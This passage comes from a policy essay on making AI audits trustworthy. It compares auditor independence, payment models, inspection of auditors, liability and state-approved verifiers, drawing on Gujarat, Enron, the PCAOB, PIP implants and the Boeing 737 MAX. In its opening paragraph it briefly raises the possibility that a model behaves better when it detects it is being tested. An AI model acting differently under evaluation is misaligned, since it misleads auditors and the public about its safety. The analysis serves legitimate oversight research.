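For the first two, AI is in some ways easier to back-check than a factory. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, but a stored copy of a model stays the same, and a second auditor can run thousands of test questions on it remotely. But a matching result shows only that the first auditor reported the test truthfully. If the benchmark is a poor measure of safety, or the model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested, both auditors will get the same misleading result.

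Judgements are harder to check because a disagreement isn't proof of leniency. Suppose auditors assess whether developers of hiring software have adequate risk assessments, and a second auditor would fail 45 in every 100. An honest first auditor might pass 15 of those 45 because the standard leaves room for different opinions, while a lenient one passes 25. A regulator would need nearly 100 back-checks to catch the lenient auditor four times in five while wrongly accusing an honest one no more than about one time in 20. If it back-checked a fifth of audits, as in Gujarat, each auditor would have to complete nearly 500 audits first. One back-check would be enough to catch an auditor who reported a ratio as 0.85 when it should be 0.67.

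A regulator could reduce the problem by asking auditors to record specific facts instead of judging whether the developer's testing was adequate. Auditors could record how many versions went on sale, how many had a dated test, and how many days each test took. This would make leniency easier to catch, but auditors might then focus on whatever is easy to count and neglect whether the testing was adequate.

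Audit results also need to have consequences for the company being audited. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because an accurate report could get their electricity cut off. New York's law on hiring software has no such penalty for a bad impact ratio.

Random assignment also needs an authority that can enforce it. The law required Gujarat's plants to be audited. Developers buy ISO/IEC 42001 certification voluntarily, so if an accreditation body began assigning certifiers at random, a developer could go to an unaccredited one instead. Assignment would be much easier to introduce for audits that a law or a large purchaser already requires. Bias audits in New York look like the best place to start, because the law already requires them and a second auditor could recalculate their main result.

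### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues say that philanthropy and AI companies now provide most of the money for outside assessment. In an appendix to their proposal for auditing frontier AI, they list several alternatives to payment by the developer. These alternatives differ a good deal in whose interests the auditor would serve.

An insurer that covers a developer against claims has a reason to want the truth, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals" for auditors, meaning the right people to hire them. Two of the paper's many co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company and so have a commercial interest in the idea, but the logic is sound for losses that the insurer would have to pay.

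However, an insurer pays only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose a developer has cover of €10 million, and there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that its system will cause €1 billion of damage. The expected damage is €1 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only €10,000, so it has little reason to pay more than that for an audit. The insurer also loses nothing when hiring software wrongly rejects applicants who never find out and never sue. It may also exclude AI from the policy altogether. Some insurers have already asked regulators for permission to do this, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly.

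An industry levy would collect money from every developer, whether or not it was due for an audit. Even a small levy could pay for many more audits than happen now. If 1,000 developers each paid €5,000 a year, for example, the fund could buy 100 audits at €50,000 each and choose which developers to audit at random. No auditor would depend on any one developer for its fees. But for auditors to be independent, someone outside the industry would have to assign the work. If a trade association ran the fund, the developers would still be choosing their auditors as a group, and the largest contributors would probably have the most say.

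A pool run by a regulator would solve that problem and is the closest of these options to the Gujarat experiment. Its main weakness is that it relies on the regulator, which may lack the expertise to choose competent auditors or the will to act on what they find. If the regulator sets the fee too low, auditors will skip the work, as they did in Gujarat before the reform. Leaving the fee open is also risky, because a client that can't change auditor has little bargaining power. Asia Business Daily's *Excessive Corporate Burden* reports that the average audit fee for listed Korean companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2022. Companies complained that they had to pay whatever the appointed auditors asked. Korea had also introduced minimum audit hours and other accounting reforms, so the appointments explain only part of the rise.

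Downstream buyers, such as the valve maker that wants to use hiring software, could also pay. In the factory inspections that Short and colleagues studied, auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer paid. Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

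But a buyer who pays for an audit gets only a small part of its value. If an audit of the hiring software costs €50,000 and is worth €2,000 to each of 100 customers, no customer will pay for it alone, even though it is worth €200,000 in total. They could share the cost, as the carmakers and aircraft manufacturers did when they set up their own schemes, but small customers in many industries would find this hard to organise. Unfair rejections also don't harm the valve maker, so an auditor working for it might not look closely at them.

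Funding from a pool or levy would do less for evaluators such as METR, which depend on developers more for access than for fees. They would also need a right of access. India's 2025 rules give auditors on government assignments such a right at industrial plants, where they may enter the premises, collect samples and see any documents the audit needs.

### Separating auditing from consulting

A less drastic reform lets clients keep choosing and paying their auditors but stops auditors from selling them anything else. Supporters usually cite Enron, an American energy company. In 2000, Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other work. If Andersen had refused to approve the accounts, it would have risked losing $52 million a year, more than twice the audit fee. Andersen approved them, and Enron went bankrupt in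 December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricts the consulting that accounting firms may sell to companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from a listed company's managers to a committee of its board, so the client still chose and paid the auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress rejected the idea.

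The main objection to separation is that consulting teaches an auditor how the client works. Dogui and colleagues cite two papers from the 1990s which argued that this could even make auditors more objective. An auditor who had helped the hiring-software developer build its testing system would know where to look for gaps. But that auditor would also be judging their own work, and people are probably less observant when they do that.

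Separating auditing from consulting also leaves the basic conflict in place. Without the consulting, Andersen would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose. The rules for certification bodies already ban them from consulting for their clients, yet ISO 9001 audits still varied a great deal in quality. A ban is worth keeping for AI auditors because it removes an extra temptation and has few drawbacks, but it doesn't replace the need to change who assigns them.

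Random assignment also loses knowledge of the client, because a new auditor has to start again. Vannutelli found that Italian towns' finances improved more when the randomly assigned auditors had more expertise, and sees a possible trade-off, since an auditor the client chose may be biased but better informed. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where a client takes a long time to understand, and Korea assigns them for three years. An AI developer could keep the same assigned auditor for two or three years and then get another at random. That would limit the time for friendships to form, which matters because returning auditors in the factory study reported fewer violations.

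Whoever assigned auditors would also have to consider what each one can do. A specialist in hiring software may be useless for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and very few organisations can evaluate frontier models. With only three or four qualified evaluators, a random draw would still stop developers from picking the friendliest, but each evaluator would know it was likely to be assigned the same developer again soon.

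Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model for frontier AI. They say there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and they call for research. The most useful study would separate the effects of the measures that Gujarat combined. For instance, it could assign some AI auditors at random without back-checks, back-check others chosen by their clients, and do both for a third group. Gujarat's 473 plants were too few for this, and few employers in New York publish bias audits, so such a trial would probably have to wait until many more employers have them done.

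## Which forms of oversight, disclosure and liability protect real assurance?

The evidence is strongest for repeat inspection of auditors' work. Surprise visits, liability and public disclosure address faults that repeat inspection can miss, but each works only under certain conditions. Governments could introduce all four while clients still choose and pay their auditors, so these measures are easier to adopt than randomly assigning auditors to clients.

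### One-day visits to certified firms

Accreditation bodies watch only some audits, and auditors may behave differently when an assessor is there. *Good Practices* (2016), a guide from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), describes a more direct check. Between 2009 and 2015, UNIDO worked with ISO and the IAF to send trained assessors to more than 1,600 ISO 9001-certified firms in 14 developing countries, including China, India and Brazil.

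During each one-day visit, the assessor graded 26 topics from 1 (little or no confidence) to 5 (a firm that others should copy). The topics included how long the certification body's audits had lasted and whether the quality manual described how the firm really worked.

Most firms did well. Typically 6 to 8 percent had unsatisfactory results, and about 1 percent left serious doubts about whether they deserved their certificates. The true figures are probably higher, because the project relied on certification bodies to name their clients and on the clients to agree to a visit. Some certification bodies refused to give any information. The firms also knew an assessor was coming, so they could prepare.

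In 564 of the visits, many of the bad results came from clients of a few certification bodies, while every visited client of some other bodies did well. This makes the method useful for finding lenient certifiers. Suppose 7 percent of a typical certifier's clients would do badly, and 30 percent of a lenient certifier's would. If an accreditation body visited 20 clients of each and investigated any certifier with four or more bad results, it would catch the lenient one about nine times in ten and investigate the typical one by mistake about one time in twenty.

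But the project can't show that such visits make audits stricter. To get firms to agree to the visits, UNIDO withheld the results from their certification and accreditation bodies, so a poor certifier faced no consequences. The IAF later published the method as optional guidance. An accreditation body that wanted to use it regularly would need a right to visit certifiers' clients, which UNIDO recommends writing into contracts. For ISO/IEC 42001, an assessor could use the day to ask the hiring-software developer for the test records of its latest version.

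### What happened when someone inspected the accountants

After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects American financial auditors under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a levy. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least every three years. Its staff review selected audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB can fine auditors or bar them from the work.

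PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46 percent of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. At the four largest firms, the figures were 26 and 20 percent. The companies' accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB also picks many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Some of the faults closely resemble ceremonial compliance. Many companies rely on a manager to review figures for errors, and auditors have to test whether that review works. In a 2013 alert to auditors, the PCAOB's staff warned that a signature alone is little or no evidence that the review was effective. The valve maker's supervisor, who signs the night shift's forms at eight in the morning, could have satisfied an auditor who checked only for signatures.

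Auditors can also make last-minute fixes when they know what will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG staff reworked some of the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for its auditors' cheating on training exams.

Still, inspection seems to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux, in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and others in countries that barred them. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. The two groups had shown no such difference before inspections began, so other differences between the countries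 are unlikely to explain the result.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, a nonprofit whose standards would need final government approval. It could hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation. It would need staff who can judge an evaluation of a frontier model, and few people outside the developers and evaluators can do that. It would also need political support. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its duties, though the provision did not survive in the Senate.

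### Surprise visits after the breast-implant fraud

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants before French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. The German company TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system as its notified body under European law. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand.

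In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make an unannounced visit to each medical device manufacturer at least once every three years, and more often for risky devices or where they suspected a problem. It said at least two auditors should spend at least a day there and test a recent sample, preferably from the production line. The Commission also advised manufacturers to tell the notified body when they would not be producing, so that auditors did not arrive at an idle factory.

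The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced visits a legal requirement but reduced the minimum to one every five years. The notified body has to schedule the visits at random, keep the schedule secret and test samples. At that rate, a fraud that lasts one year has about a 20 percent chance of coinciding with a visit. The rule is therefore more likely to catch long frauds like PIP's than short ones.

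The Quebec interviews and the factory inspections give mixed evidence on whether unannounced visits work. Much of the European rule's value probably comes from the samples, because PIP could hide drums of silicone more easily than change what was already inside the implants.

An auditor can test an AI product such as the hiring software on any day through an ordinary customer's account, without the developer knowing. Surprise is harder when the auditor wants to see internal records, because the developer has to give access to its systems or premises. A right to draw records from a random past date would work nearly as well as a surprise inspection, provided the developer can't alter the records afterwards.

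### Can people who never hired the certifier sue it?

PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, with which they had no contract. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to assess PIP's quality system, not to test implants. Any certifier of an AI management system could make the same defence.

One German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2017 the court ruled that assessments by notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law decides whether patients can claim compensation. It also ruled that, under the rules then in force, a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take every step needed to do its job. Germany's Federal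 Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because nobody had shown that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence.

French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A court in Toulon ruled in 2013 that it had. An appeal court reversed this ruling in 2015, France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Much of the argument concerned PIP's accounts. PIP had bought too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold, and an auditor could have discovered this by comparing purchases with production.

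Liability raises P, the penalty in the inequality for when leniency is profitable, without a regulator having to find the fault first. But the German result also shows that if a certifier is liable only when it ignores a warning, it has a reason not to look for warnings. A better rule would list a few checks that every auditor must make and hold the auditor liable for harm those checks would have prevented. For the hiring software, one check might be to compare the list of released versions with the dated test results.

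Even a good liability rule helps only people who know they have been harmed and can prove why. A woman with a ruptured implant can see a surgeon and sue, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked them. Lawsuits are also slow, as the French cases show. If damages could exceed what insurers will cover, careful auditors might leave the market along with careless ones.

### When the company inspects itself

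Some regulators let a company do part of the inspection itself because its engineers know the product best. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises certain Boeing employees to approve designs and tests on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to put the FAA's requirements first.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX under this arrangement. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. A new piece of flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not know this when they decided what pilots needed to be told. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS in both the 2018 and 2019 crashes.

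A congressional investigation published an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 percent of the authorised employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. Almost a third worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had evidence of the conflict two years before the first crash, although the survey doesn't prove that pressure caused the MCAS failures.

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and managers are forbidden by law from interfering with them. In 2019, the FAA also took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX from Boeing, and in September 2025 the two began alternating weeks. This lets the FAA compare its own findings with Boeing's, and a similar arrangement would be an inexpensive check on AI developers that assess themselves.

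Most high-risk AI in the EU will go through self-assessment, and a developer of hiring software knows more about its product than the regulator does, much as Boeing did. Unlike Boeing, it doesn't have to name an employee who answers to the regulator. Delegation is hard to avoid when outsiders lack the expertise, but the Boeing case suggests that a regulator should assess for itself any part of the system that has changed a lot since its last review.

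### What should auditors have to publish?

A pump maker first needs to know whether a certificate is real. Britain published a register of certified firms in the 1980s, but by 2016 several attempts to create a worldwide register had largely failed. UNIDO explains that some certification bodies kept their client lists secret because they feared rivals would poach the clients. The IAF has since opened a searchable database, IAF CertSearch. Buyers can use it, like the aerospace industry's database, to detect forged certificates but not undeserved ones.

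A certificate's scope should be as easy to find as the certificate itself. If the hiring-software developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only its chatbot, the register should show that limit beside the company's name.

It is harder to get failed audits published. In New York, nobody can distinguish an employer that hid a bad bias audit from one that never had an audit. If auditors had to register each audit when they signed the contract, readers could see which results were missing and ask those employers why. But publication gives clients more to lose from a bad result, so they will press auditors harder for a good one. Publication therefore needs to be combined with back-checks.

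Readers also need to know how much an auditor accepted on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The table shows roughly what a clean result at each level should rule out.

| Level | How the auditors work | What a clean result should exclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They assess particular systems and rely heavily on what the company provides | Faults that show up in those tests and documents | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
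| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | Also many conflicts between the company's claims and its records | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | They take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of systems and processes | Also most faults outside what the company would choose to show | Not yet feasible |
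| AAL-4 | They verify enough to detect a company that is trying to mislead them | Also any deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

The two highest levels need techniques that don't exist yet, and the paper calls for research and pilots to develop them. TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP would rank near the bottom, since they depended on PIP's honesty. Printing the level on the front of an audit report would alert readers when an audit relied on the company's honesty in this way. But a label such as "AAL-2" could become unreliable if auditors assign it to their own audits, so someone else would have to check that the work matched the level.

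AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. If developers and evaluators followed it, readers would not have to check each contract to learn, for instance, whether the developer could veto the report. The standard is voluntary and evaluators wrote it themselves, so its effect will depend on whether regulators, insurers or large customers insist on it.

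### Should states approve private verifiers?

In early December 2026, no American state had a working scheme for approving AI verifiers, but California and Connecticut had passed laws to create them. The laws call these verifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that the state would approve to assess AI systems.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two Californian laws on 9 September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and the procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the developer it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. That rule prevents a developer from paying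 more for a favorable assessment, but an IVO may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not sell audits of compliance with state law. The public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can remove auditors from it. The legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

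Connecticut's governor signed the state's law on 2 June (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) sets up a pilot with at most five IVOs, from October 2027 to March 2031. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The state can drop an IVO if a serious flaw in the IVO's methods results in a model it verified causing the kind of harm the IVO was meant to prevent.

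Virginia has ordered only a study, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes IVOs. Illinois required audits but did not set up a system to approve the auditors. From January 2028, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies of that size. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the first in any state.

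Congress could still override all of this. A House proposal from June would suspend state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A bill introduced in July proposes federal audits of frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

The case for IVOs is that governments lack technical staff and write rules slowly. Fathom argues that the state should set the safety goals and let competing experts design the tests, since they can update them as soon as the models change. New York's weak enforcement of its hiring law supports the point about technical staff. OpenAI supported both Californian laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them and warned that California would add its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed,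 according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

The main danger is that verifiers will compete on leniency, especially if their approval protects developers in court. An early draft of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of facing a $100 million claim, and approval would cut its chance of losing from 50 to 25 percent. Approval is then worth $500,000 a year to the developer, whether the verifier is strict or lenient. Every IVO will be new, and in New York, new emissions testers gave in to competition more than established ones did.

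The final laws are much safer. In California, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a court can ask how good the audit was. A strict verifier's approval should therefore help a developer more than a lenient one's, provided that judges and juries can tell them apart. Connecticut allows verification as evidence only in private suits over injury or property damage, and only for the risks the IVO checked. Developers can't use it against the state, or if they misled the IVO or ignored the corrections it required.

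Connecticut's limit of five IVOs also restrains competition, but letting each one propose its own acceptable level of risk encourages it. A buyer who sees two seals won't know which was harder to get. The state could fix this by setting one acceptable level for each risk and sending its own testers to re-examine a random sample of verified models.

### Which remedy addresses which fault?

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Main weakness |
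|---|---|---|
| Short repeat visits to certified firms | Lenient or careless certifiers | Little effect unless bad results cost the certifier something |
| A permanent inspector of auditors | Audits with too little evidence behind them | Needs scarce experts and lasting political support |
| Unannounced visits with product samples | Cramming and hidden evidence | Rare visits miss short frauds |
| Liability to people outside the contract | Harm to people who never chose the auditor | Slow, and useless to people who don't know they were harmed |
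| Limits on delegation to the company | Pressure on employees who inspect their own employer | The regulator may lack the knowledge to take over |
| Public registers that show scope | Forged and misleading certificates | Can't show whether a certificate is deserved |
| Registration of audits before they start | Suppressed bad results | Clients press harder for a good result |
| Assurance levels and AEF-1 | Audits that rest on the company's word or on restrictive terms | Can become badges if nobody checks them |
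| State-approved verifiers | Governments' lack of technical expertise | Verifiers may compete on leniency if approval brings legal protection |
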